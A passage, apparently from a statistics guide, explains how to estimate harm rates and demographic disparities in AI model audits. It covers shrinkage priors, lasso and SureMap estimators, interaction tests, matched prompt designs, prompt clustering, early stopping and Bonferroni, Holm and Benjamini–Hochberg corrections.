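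A prior that treats all values of $\tau$ as equally plausible needs at least three groups to give a valid answer, and it puts too much weight on very large values. Age in the invented audit has only two values, too few for this prior. The data contain a single gap between older and younger people, which is little evidence of how large such gaps usually are. Evaluators often give a two-valued attribute an ordinary regression coefficient instead, with no $\tau$, and apply shrinkage only to the combinations.

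Röver and colleagues also advise against the inverse-gamma prior, which some analysts choose for mathematical convenience, because it is sensitive to its exact settings and often favours very large spreads. They prefer distributions that are roughly flat near zero and then fall away, such as the half-normal, which is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. The half-Student-t and half-Cauchy have similar shapes but give more probability to surprisingly large spreads. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) also describes a prior on the shrinkage, in which every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for a group with a typical standard error.

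To check how much the choice matters, the evaluator can stretch or compress the prior and run the analysis again. Here are the results for group G under ordinary shrinkage, using half-normal priors of three widths:

| Scale of the half-normal prior | Prior probability is 95% that τ is below | Estimate for G | Standard deviation of G's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 11.6% | 2.9 points |
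| 5 points | 9.8 points | 12.7% | 4.2 points |
| 10 points | 19.6 points | 13.6% | 5.2 points |

Empirical Bayes with a $\tau$ of 3.2 points gave almost the same estimate as the middle row, 12.8%, but a standard deviation of only 3.0 points. The standard deviation is smaller because empirical Bayes leaves out the uncertainty about $\tau$. Quadrupling the width of the prior changes G's estimate by only two points but nearly doubles the stated uncertainty, so an evaluator should report the prior and at least one alternative.

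If the choice remains unclear, Röver and colleagues suggest that overestimating $\tau$, within reasonable limits, is often less harmful than underestimating it. Overestimating $\tau$ shrinks the group estimates less and leaves wider intervals.

### A lasso regression with an indicator for every group

Herlihy and colleagues reach a similar compromise without specifying distributions for the effects. Their regression has an indicator for every attribute value and another for every complete combination. The diabetes data need 42 of these: four for race, four for age, two for gender and 32 for the combinations. It can also include averages of other facts about each group, such as how many earlier hospital visits its patients had. Let $x_{gj}$ be the value of feature $j$ for group $g$. The method chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

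$$\sum_g \frac{1}{s_g^2}\Bigl(\theta_0 + \sum_j \theta_j x_{gj} - \hat p_g\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

The left-hand sum penalises predictions that differ from the raw means, more heavily for groups with small standard errors. The right-hand sum, known as the *lasso* penalty, penalises each coefficient in proportion to its size. When $\lambda$ is zero, the combination indicators reproduce the raw means exactly, and when $\lambda$ is very large, every group gets the same rate.

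At intermediate values of $\lambda$, an indicator stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty on its coefficient. A combination with six patients can improve the fit only slightly, so its coefficient is usually zero and the model estimates the group from its attributes alone. A multilevel model would shrink the same coefficient without removing it. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to nine tenths of the data and testing its predictions on the remaining tenth.

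The study treated results from all 73,988 hospital admissions as the true values. It then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and used each to estimate six measures of a readmission model's performance in each of the 32 groups. James–Stein, empirical Bayes and structured regression had similar errors, all substantially lower than those of the raw means. Structured regression tended to do best in groups of up to 25 patients, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in larger ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from shrinking the estimates, which all three methods do, though the extra structure also helped.

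Structured regression also provides usable confidence intervals. Lasso estimates are biased by design, so intervals based only on their variance are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues used a bootstrap procedure designed for the lasso. Their intervals had close to the intended coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones.

The intervals from model-based metrics, a method from Miller and colleagues, did worse. The method fits a multilevel model to the scores that a classifier gives to people in each group, simulates many scores from the fitted model, and calculates the performance measure from them. In the diabetes test, its intervals were the narrowest among the three methods compared, but they missed the true value far more often than they should have. Its estimates were also less accurate than those from structured regression.

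One possible reason is that Herlihy and colleagues used model-based metrics without indicators for complete combinations of attributes, so the fitted model could not represent a group that differed from what its attributes predicted. Miller and colleagues recommend comparing the fitted model with each group's actual distribution of scores, and using the raw estimates if no model fits well. Their method also needs a continuous score, which an audit with yes-or-no verdicts doesn't have.

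### SureMap and Stein's unbiased risk estimate

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) returns to normal distributions and adds the effects directly to the rates, as in the table above. For three attributes, its prior has eight variances: one for a shift common to all groups, three for single attributes, three for pairs such as age with race, and one for the combination of all three. The more attributes two groups share, the more closely related their rates are. For example, older Black women and older Black men share the effects of being older, of being Black, and of being both.

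Choosing eight variances from a few noisy rates would be difficult by trial and error. Khodak and colleagues choose them with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates an estimator's total squared error without knowing the true rates. Let $\tilde p_k$ be the adjusted estimate for group $k$. If all $K$ groups have the same standard error $s$, the formula is

$$\sum_k(\tilde p_k - \hat p_k)^2 - Ks^2 + 2s^2\sum_k\frac{\partial \tilde p_k}{\partial \hat p_k}$$

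The squared distances increase the estimated error when the estimates are far from the raw means. The derivatives increase it when each estimate follows its own raw mean too closely and so reproduces the noise. For the raw means themselves, the distances are zero and each derivative is one, so the formula gives $Ks^2$, their true expected error. For a constant estimate, the derivatives are zero, so the formula gives the squared distances minus the amount that noise is expected to contribute to them. SureMap searches for the variances that minimise this estimated error.

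When groups differ in size, SureMap weights each group's squared error by its sample size, so a five-point error for group A counts twenty times as much as the same error for group G. Its choice of variances will therefore depend mostly on what works best for the large groups, which may not be what an evaluator worried about G would want.

Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap in three settings. They estimated a classifier's error rate for 36 groups of diabetes patients, the error rate of Llama 3 70B when it predicted incomes from census records, and the word error rate of a small Whisper speech-recognition model across ages and sexes. They drew 200 samples of each size. On the patient and census data, SureMap was significantly more accurate than the raw means, a James–Stein estimator and structured regression, especially for small groups. On the speech data, it was about as accurate as James–Stein.

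In a further test on US census data, adding effects for single attributes made the estimates much more accurate, but adding effects for pairs of attributes made them slightly less accurate. An evaluator with only a few prompts per group can probably leave out the pair effects.

SureMap can also use results from other organisations that tested the same model. In the census test, each of 50 states and territories represented one organisation evaluating the same income classifier. When they shared group averages and counts, the typical error was about half that of the raw means, though two of the fifty had larger errors. A developer could share these averages and counts without releasing any prompts.

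### Is the harm greater than the sum of its parts?

A model might treat older Black women badly only because it treats older people, Black people and women badly, or it might treat them badly in a way that no single attribute explains. In the first, additive case, fixing the three separate problems would also fix the combined one, but in the second it might not.

Herlihy and colleagues test for this by fitting two regressions, one with only the attributes and another that adds their interactions. They then use an F-test to check whether the added terms improve the fit by more than chance would. In one artificial dataset, they made the rates depend on a combination of age and race, and the test detected the interaction ($p = 0.002$). But the test also indicated an interaction ($p < 0.001$) in a dataset where the rates depended only on patients' number of diagnoses, even though the regression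 included that number.

The estimated interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the harm rate is 5% for people with neither of two attributes and 10% for people with just one. If the effects add up on the rate scale, people with both should have a rate of 15%. If they add up on the log-odds scale, the expected rate is 19%. A true rate of 19% would therefore mean four points of extra harm on the rate scale but no interaction on the log-odds scale. Evaluators should choose the scale before they look at the results.

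Failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that none exists. If two attributes define four groups with $n$ prompts each, and a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, then the estimated average gap for one attribute has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The interaction is the difference between two gaps, and its estimate has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average gap therefore takes four times as many prompts. If the interaction is half as large as the average gap, detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times as many.

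Small groups make this much worse. An additive model fitted to the other seven groups in the invented audit predicts a harm rate of 14.3% for G. G's raw mean is almost 16 points higher, but that difference has a standard error of about 10.6 points. If being an older Black woman added ten points to the harm rate beyond the separate effects of the three attributes, a test of this one group would detect it only about one time in six.

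Herlihy and colleagues also reanalysed five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. The interaction between race and gender was significant when they treated every recording as independent ($p < 0.001$), but not when they first averaged each speaker's recordings. The evidence for separate effects of race and gender remained after averaging. They concluded that the data supported additive harm, and that an interaction might still exist.

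Social scientists often estimate the size of the interactions instead of testing for them. Their method is called *multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (MAIHDA). As *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (2022) explains in a study of London pupils, the analyst fits two multilevel models. The first includes only an effect for each combination of attributes, and the second adds a separate effect for each attribute. The variance that remains between combinations in the second model, $\tau_{\text{comb}}^2$, is the part that the separate effects don't explain.

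Shrinking the interaction estimates also reduces false positives. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) describes a 2019 simulation study by Bell and colleagues in which MAIHDA produced fewer false interactions than a regression with a separate, unshrunk coefficient for every combination. However, MAIHDA also shrinks the estimates of real interactions in tiny groups.

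*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) gave four inexpensive language models 120 patient profiles, one for each combination of five races, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each model filled in a depression questionnaire as each patient, 30 times with each of two prompt styles. After adjusting for the number of terms, an additive regression on the patients' attributes explained 94.7% of the variance in average scores, and adding every two-way interaction raised this to 95.8%.

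The improvement was statistically significant ($F = 4.24$), but it depended heavily on which models were in the pool, and $F$ fell to 1.70 without GLM-4.7. Among high-income profiles, transgender women scored about 0.4 points below the additive prediction on a 24-point scale, and among middle-income profiles the pattern reversed, so the interactions didn't show harm accumulating. The study measured simulated depression, so it doesn't show whether harm rates would behave the same way, but it suggests that evaluators should check for interactions in each model separately.

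### When a cell is nearly empty

A multilevel model can produce an estimate even for a group with almost no data. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) is an early example from chatbot research. In the study, 252 people rated the safety of 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. The researchers then used Bayesian multilevel models to estimate how the ratings varied between groups of raters defined by race, gender, age and education.

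The study had over 100,000 ratings, but only ten of the raters were Indigenous, and seven had a race recorded as "Other." Seven raters also had "Other" for education. For the interaction between these two categories, one model gave an odds ratio of 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.038 to 27.866. This interval is too wide to rule out a large interaction, since the odds of a less safe rating could be 26 times lower or 28 times higher than the separate effects imply. Several other combinations had nearly identical results.

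This happens when a prior has almost no data to update it. The models estimated the spread among raters and among conversations, but gave each demographic interaction a fixed prior centred on no effect. They didn't estimate a common spread for the interactions, such as $\tau_{\text{comb}}$, so the better-measured combinations couldn't help narrow the range for the others.

A multilevel model can also make the estimate for a small cell look remarkable. Homan and colleagues highlight an odds ratio of 3.12 for Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education, and call it "staggering." The estimate is based on at most ten people, has an interval from 0.79 to 15.71, and was the largest of the seven interactions between race and that level of education. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that, overall, the interactions barely improved the models' predictions of new ratings.

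### Multilevel models in current AI evaluations

Software for these models is now easy to find. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) released a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluation results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used it to study how estimates changed with the amount of data. In a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that also accounted for the grouping. The paper still finds that such models are largely absent from AI evaluation.

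Bias audits have begun to use multilevel models. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models to choose between two names and fitted a mixed-effects (multilevel) model to the choices. The language models strongly preferred whichever name came first, so the regression measured how the second name's demographic attributes changed its chance of being chosen.

Logistic multilevel models can fail when the outputs hardly vary. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) had models rate the emotions that different personas would feel about news headlines. It considered a multilevel model with an effect for each headline, but some language models gave most headlines the same rating whichever persona they were given. Only headlines whose ratings changed between personas could provide information about demographic effects. The estimated variance between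 headlines became extreme, and the odds ratios for the personas' demographics were inflated and unstable. The paper instead reported odds ratios averaged over all the headlines.

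## Accounting for differences between prompts

Empirical Bayes and multilevel models can improve the estimates from an existing set of prompts. Some evaluators would rather improve the prompts first. If group G's ten prompts ask about medication and group A's two hundred ask for recipes, part of the gap between the groups comes from the topics, and shrinkage can't determine how much. These evaluators would write *matched prompts*, which are identical except for the group named in them, and choose an estimator afterwards.

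### The same prompts for every group

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score, and suppose two groups have $n$ prompts each. If the prompts are different, the variances of the two raw means add, so the estimated gap has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. If the prompts match, the two scores for a prompt tend to rise and fall together, because a provocative request is usually provocative whoever it mentions. With a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the gap is

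$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

When $\rho$ is 0.8, the variance with matched prompts is a fifth of the variance with unmatched ones, so one matched prompt gives as precise an estimate as five unmatched prompts.

The invented audit used 465 prompts for eight groups. For almost the same number of outputs, the evaluator could have written 58 prompts and run each one for all eight groups. Here is how precisely each design estimates the gap between G and A, if both have a true harm rate of 10.5%:

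| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 prompts for G, 200 different ones for A | 9.9 points |
| 58 different prompts for each group | 5.7 points |
| The same 58 prompts for both groups, ρ = 0.8 | 2.5 points |

Matching makes only the comparison more precise. G's own harm rate would still have a standard error of 4.0 points, the same as with 58 unmatched prompts.

The comparison also depends on very few prompts, because with these figures only about two of the 58 would produce a harmful output for one group but not the other. About one time in nine, no prompt would differ between the groups in this way, and the estimated gap and its textbook standard error would both be zero. Small matched samples therefore still need an interval designed for pairs, such as Bonett and Price's.

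Even when prompts are matched, a judge can score groups differently if it reacts to the group named in the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would, gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. To correct this in training, they swap the demographic words in one of the answers and then score both answers under the same prompt. An evaluator could do the same with a judge.

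They also label each of their roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether race or gender should affect the answer. Without these labels, an auditor could mistake appropriate differences, such as medical advice that depends on sex, for bias.

### Why repeated outputs can't remove all the noise

In a *crossed* design, every prompt appears with every group. The score of output $k$ for prompt $i$ and group $g$ is then

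$$y_{igk} = \mu + \alpha_g + \pi_i + \gamma_{ig} + \varepsilon_{igk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\alpha_g$ is the group effect, which the evaluator wants to compare across groups. The prompt effect, $\pi_i$, accounts for some prompts being riskier for every group. The prompt-by-group effect, $\gamma_{ig}$, allows the gap between groups to depend on the prompt. For example, a model might give older women worse advice about money but not about travel. The last term, $\varepsilon_{igk}$, is the randomness between repeated outputs.

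Subtracting one group's score from another's on the same prompt cancels $\pi_i$ but not $\gamma_{ig}$. With $n$ prompts and $K$ outputs for each prompt and group, the variance of the estimated gap is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_\gamma^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{K}\right)$$

As with a single group's rate, sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the right-hand term. The variance can't fall below $2\sigma_\gamma^2/n$, and only adding prompts lowers that limit.

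Suppose that prompt effects account for 80% of the variance of a single score, prompt-by-group effects for 10% and randomness for 10%. This gives the correlation of 0.8 used above. Taking ten outputs per prompt instead of one would reduce the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.9, and taking infinitely many would reduce it to 1.8. Writing another 58 prompts and taking one output from each would also reduce it to 1.8, with a fifth as many outputs as taking ten per prompt.

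The floor doesn't apply when the evaluator cares only about the prompts tested, such as a fixed list of known problem prompts. The prompt-by-group effects are then part of what they want to measure. With ten outputs per prompt, the standard error would be 0.6 points instead of 1.9, so the same data can show a clear gap on the list without showing one in the wider population of prompts. NIST makes the same point about comparing two models on a benchmark.

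An evaluator can make this choice without noticing, through the model they fit in statistical software. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested models on the same prompts under several conditions, and fitted mixed models with a random intercept for each prompt, which represents $\pi_i$. A mixed model with no other prompt term assumes that the gap between conditions is the same for every prompt, so it treats $\gamma_{ig}$ as ordinary noise that repeated outputs can average away. In the example above, it would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for ten outputs per prompt. To represent a wider population of prompts, it would also need a prompt-by-group term, often called a random slope.

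### Seventy decisions, 135 people

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known audit of this kind. It tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. The researchers used a language model to generate 96 decision topics and a template for each, with gaps for age, race and gender, and kept 70 of them. They filled each template with all 135 combinations of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts.

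They read the model's probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers, so their data had almost no randomness between outputs. They converted the probabilities to log-odds and fitted a mixed-effects model. Its fixed effects were age, gender and race, measured relative to a 60-year-old white man, and its random effects were the template and the interactions between the template and each attribute. These three kinds of effect correspond to $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\gamma$.

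"Yes" was meant to be the favourable answer in every template. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and to disfavour people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when a name implied the attributes than when the prompt stated them. Some instructions, such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the differences.

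An effect of 1.0 on the log-odds scale would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. An average on this scale therefore doesn't convert directly into a difference in rates.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried a much simpler analysis. For each template, they subtracted the baseline group's average score from another group's average. They then averaged these differences across templates and calculated the standard error from the spread of the differences. The estimates and error bars were very similar to those from the mixed model.

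The balanced design explains why. Take the comparison between Black and white people. In template $j$, each race has 27 prompts, one for every combination of age and gender, so the difference between the averages,

$$d_j = \bar y_{j,\text{Black}} - \bar y_{j,\text{white}}$$

cancels the template's own effect and the effects of age and gender. What remains is the average effect of race, the extra effect of race in that template, and some leftover noise. A mixed model would weight each $d_j$ by $1/(\sigma_d^2 + s_j^2)$, where $\sigma_d$ is how much the real difference varies between templates and $s_j$ is the standard error within template $j$. Since every template has the same number of prompts, $s_j$ is the same for all of them, and so are the weights. The mixed model's estimate is then just the average of the 70 differences.

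The standard error is the standard deviation of the $d_j$ divided by $\sqrt{70}$. It accounts for both the real variation between templates and the leftover noise, because both contribute to the spread of the $d_j$. Treating the comparison's 3,780 prompts as independent would ignore that they cover only 70 situations.

A mixed model is more useful when some data are missing, for example because the language model refused some prompts for some groups. The estimates for each template then differ in precision and should have different weights, and simple averages may no longer cancel the effects of age and gender. A mixed model can also shrink the noisy estimates for individual templates.

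### When matched prompts don't match

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, checked whether the 9,450 prompts differed only in the person described. They sorted the prompts into 1,890 sets of five that shared a scenario, age and gender and should have differed only in race. After removing the word for race and correcting for "a" and "an," they found that 1,729 sets (91.48%) still weren't identical. Of the sets that should have differed only in age, 98.48% had other differences.

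A language model had written the variants and had also changed other things. Its descriptions of 60-year-old military recruits ranged from "young" to "elderly." A prompt about a film award had no typing errors for a 30-year-old white man but five for a Native American woman of the same age.

A single misspelled word makes a set count as non-identical, so the 91.48% doesn't measure how much the results changed. Random changes in wording act like additional prompt-by-group effects. They lower $\rho$ and widen the interval, but the interval remains valid. However, if one group's prompts consistently contain more errors or warmer descriptions, the comparison is biased, and adding templates written the same way won't remove the bias.

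The clearest patterns Christian and Mazor report for the whole dataset concern gender. The person's pronouns changed partway through about a quarter of the prompts about women and 22% of those about men, but only 0.3% of those about non-binary people. For race, they give striking examples but no comparable totals, so it's harder to tell which way the wording might have shifted the results.

They also rejected five scenarios. In two of them, "yes" was the unfavourable answer, as in whether to suspend someone's account permanently. If a model favoured a group equally in all 70 decisions, having two of them reversed would reduce the measured effect by about 6%. Another scenario specified the therapist's gender and the patient's race.

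Their replacement uses code to fill fixed templates with the right pronouns and verb forms. It combines 65 scenarios with two genders and four races, which gives 520 prompts. They dropped age because it made too many scenarios absurd, such as one about a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. On the new prompts, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model still gave systematically more favourable answers for some groups. Both favoured Black people even when told to ignore race and gender. This matches the direction of the Claude 2.0 result, but it doesn't show how much the faulty wording contributed to that result, because the models are different.

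Code that fills fixed templates is also easier to check. A person can read 70 templates in under two hours, by one estimate, but few teams could read 9,450 prompts.

### Is the change larger than a paraphrase would cause?

Even a one-word substitution changes the prompt's wording as well as the group, and models can be sensitive to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 919 medical questions. The model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead.

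They then applied this comparison to the 70 decision scenarios, using two Llama 3.1 models. For each of 14 demographic changes, they had a language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about as many words as the demographic change did. The larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" were 1.00 higher on average for a Black person than for the white baseline, a large shift. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases in either model.

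However, these tests, like flip rates, measured how much the answers changed but not in which direction. A paraphrase may move the log-odds just as far, but up in some scenarios and down in others, so the null result doesn't rule out consistent discrimination. In a separate test on job biographies, Yang and colleagues used a regression that accounts for direction and found a small but clear gender bias.

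Paraphrases are also a stricter control than repeated outputs. On another set of medical cases, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an evaluator who uses only repeated runs as a baseline could easily mistake sensitivity to wording for bias.

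Another way to deal with wording is to include several versions of each prompt. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reused the 70 templates in Dutch and English, with 36 profiles, five ways of indicating each profile and six sets of instructions. Combining all of these gives 151,200 decision prompts. Averaging over them removes much of the effect of particular words and names, but the audit still covers only 70 situations.

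### Mixed models and simple averages in current practice

HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a single model that groups repeated outputs by prompt, prompts by topic, and topics by broader domain. In one demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues ran AI agents on 165 tasks, with ten attempts per task in each setting. For most tasks, the agents succeeded either every time or never, so further attempts at the same tasks would have added little information. A model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the results better than one that didn't.

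The framework's rule for equivalence is risky for small groups. Luettgau and colleagues consider two models equivalent when one model's interval lies completely inside the other's. In the invented audit, group A's interval lies inside group H's, which is so wide (0% to 28%) only because H has ten prompts. By this rule, we would conclude that the model treats A and H equally well.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency, compares mixed models with simpler methods more directly, using 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Its "regression-free" method averages the scores without modelling question difficulty. A generalised linear mixed model estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. When the mixed model's assumptions held, the two methods gave similar estimates of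 accuracy on the wider population of questions, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals.

The gain from narrower intervals is less certain in small audits because it depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but thirty prompts provide little data for doing so. In a balanced audit, averaging the differences within each prompt is a good starting point, and if a mixed model gives a very different answer, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

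The mixed model can also help an evaluator decide whether to add questions or collect more outputs per question. On two reasoning tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%. For questions about tables, each model was fairly consistent when it answered the same question repeatedly, but its performance varied more from question to question. The reverse was true for questions about logical fallacies. An evaluator could make the estimate for tables more precise mainly by adding questions, while repeated outputs would help more with the estimate for logical fallacies.

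### Near-duplicate prompts

The formulas above assume that the prompts are independent of each other, but evaluators often write several versions of the same idea. The 70 decision templates include three about approving a loan and two about approving a mortgage. If $n$ prompts come in families of $m$, and scores within a family have correlation $r$, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

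Suppose group C's 60 prompts are 12 families of five, with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ within each family. They provide only as much information as 20 independent prompts, and the standard error of C's harm rate rises from 4.0 to 6.9 points. In a matched audit, $r$ is the correlation between the differences within a family.

Often nobody has labelled the families. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find them automatically. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists, and an algorithm groups the closest ones together. Because the number of families is unknown, the method averages over plausible family counts, giving more weight to those that fit the results better. It treats every prompt in a family as having the same success rate and counts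 every family equally towards the overall rate.

In tests on four sets of attack prompts and two small models, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The paper's method reduced the error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

Giving each family of attacks equal weight can also change the comparison between models. In one set of attacks, the ordinary success rates were 31% against one model and 21% against the other, but the adjusted rates were 26% and 24%. Both pairs are valid. The ordinary rates describe the prompts as written, where larger families count for more, and the adjusted rates describe a mix in which every kind of attack is equally common.

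The method's intervals are too narrow for claims about new kinds of attack, though. The overall rate is an average over the families in the test, and the interval reflects uncertainty about those families' rates but not about which families the evaluator happened to include. This is why the interval for the first of those models could shrink from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the method had found fewer independent samples.

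### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Most audits fix the number of outputs in advance, which wastes effort on groups whose estimates are already precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a UK AI Security Institute package that checks the uncertainty interval during the evaluation and stops once it is narrower than a chosen width. It can stop repeating a single prompt or stop testing a whole group of prompts. In nine test settings, each planned with about 200 prompts and ten outputs per prompt, it would have cut the number of outputs by between 57% and 97%. The average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

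Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is safer than stopping as soon as a disparity looks significant, which would favour disparities exaggerated by chance. But when harm is rare, this rule can stop sampling too early, because a run of clean outputs quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. With a uniform prior and a 97% interval, 68 clean outputs are enough to bring the width below five points. If the true harm rate were 3%, the first 68 outputs would all be clean about one time in eight.

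As a safeguard, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. In the same example, it would then stop after about 350 clean outputs. The safeguard applies only to low rates because Pilditch designed it to catch rare successes at dangerous tasks. An evaluator should score harmful outputs as 1, because scoring harmless outputs as 1 would put the estimated rate near 100% when harm is rare, and the safeguard wouldn't apply.

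A narrow interval may also miss the true rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The method assumes that prompts within a group are exchangeable and arrive in random order. If the mild prompts come first, the evaluation may stop before it reaches the provocative ones.

For groups with few prompts, the saving may be small. The package's second rule stops when the interval is barely shrinking, which can happen while it is still wide. Group G could reach that point with ten prompts and many outputs per prompt, because the variation between prompts would remain.

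A matched audit should also stop all groups together. If group A stops after 40 prompts and group G continues to 100, G's last 60 prompts have no match in A, and the comparison loses the precision that matching was supposed to provide.

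## Testing many groups at once

Matched prompts make each comparison more precise, but an audit of twenty groups still makes twenty comparisons. If the evaluator publishes a list of groups that the model treats worse, some may be there by chance. A false alarm can lead a developer to retrain a model to fix a problem it doesn't have, and readers who see several alarms disappear on retesting may ignore a real one. Supporters of error control therefore want any audit that names groups to limit how often it names a group wrongly.

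Take the earlier audit of 20 groups with 20 prompts each, and suppose that a large previous test has established a baseline harm rate of 10%. A group's *p-value* is the probability of getting at least as many harmful outputs as the evaluator observed if the group's true rate were 10%. For $x$ harmful outputs in $n$ prompts and a baseline of $p_0$, it is

$$\sum_{j=x}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_0^{\,j}(1-p_0)^{n-j}$$

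| Harmful outputs in 20 prompts | p-value | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.133 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.043 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.011 | 58% |
| 7 | 0.0024 | 39% |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 23% |

An ordinary 5% test flags every group with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which here means every group with at least five harmful outputs. It detects a group with a true rate of 30% in 76% of audits. But if all 20 groups have the baseline rate, it flags at least one of them in 59% of audits.

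### Bonferroni and Holm

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below a chosen level $\alpha$ by flagging only groups with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. If $m_0$ groups have the baseline rate, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m$, which is no more than $\alpha$.

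With 20 groups and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is 0.0025, and a group needs seven harmful outputs to be flagged. The chance of any false alarm falls from 59% to under 5%, but the chance of detecting a true rate of 30% falls from 76% to 39%. The evaluator would need about 50 prompts per group to recover the lost sensitivity. The test would then flag a group at 13 harmful outputs and detect a 30% rate 78% of the time.

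Holm's method has the same guarantee and never flags fewer groups. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cut-off and flags every group before that point.

The looser cut-offs are safe because each one depends on how many groups remain. Just before Holm's method makes its first false alarm, every group it has flagged has a real disparity, so all $m_0$ baseline groups remain and the cut-off is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false alarm therefore requires at least one baseline group to have a p-value of at most $\alpha/m_0$, and the chance of that is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$.

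### Benjamini–Hochberg

An evaluator who plans to investigate every flagged group may accept a few false alarms if most flags are right. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, counted as zero when there are no flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it in three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$.
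3. Flag the groups at ranks 1 to $k$.

Suppose the six worst groups in the audit have 9, 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5 harmful outputs, and the other 14 have 4 or fewer each.

| Rank | Harmful outputs | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
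| 4 | 6 | 0.0113 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0113 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0432 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |
| Groups flagged | | | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Benjamini–Hochberg flags the fourth group, even though its p-value is above its own cut-off, because the fifth group meets its cut-off. A cut-off of $t$ flags at most $mt$ baseline groups on average. If it flags $R$ groups in total, the share that are false positives is roughly $mt/R$ or less. The procedure uses the highest cut-off that keeps $mt/R$ within 5%.

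In an audit of this size, Benjamini–Hochberg detects only slightly more than Bonferroni. If five of the 20 groups have a true rate of 30%, it detects each of them about 42% of the time, compared with 39% for Bonferroni. It flags a group with six harmful outputs, rather than requiring seven, only when at least five groups have six or more, which happens in about 11% of audits.

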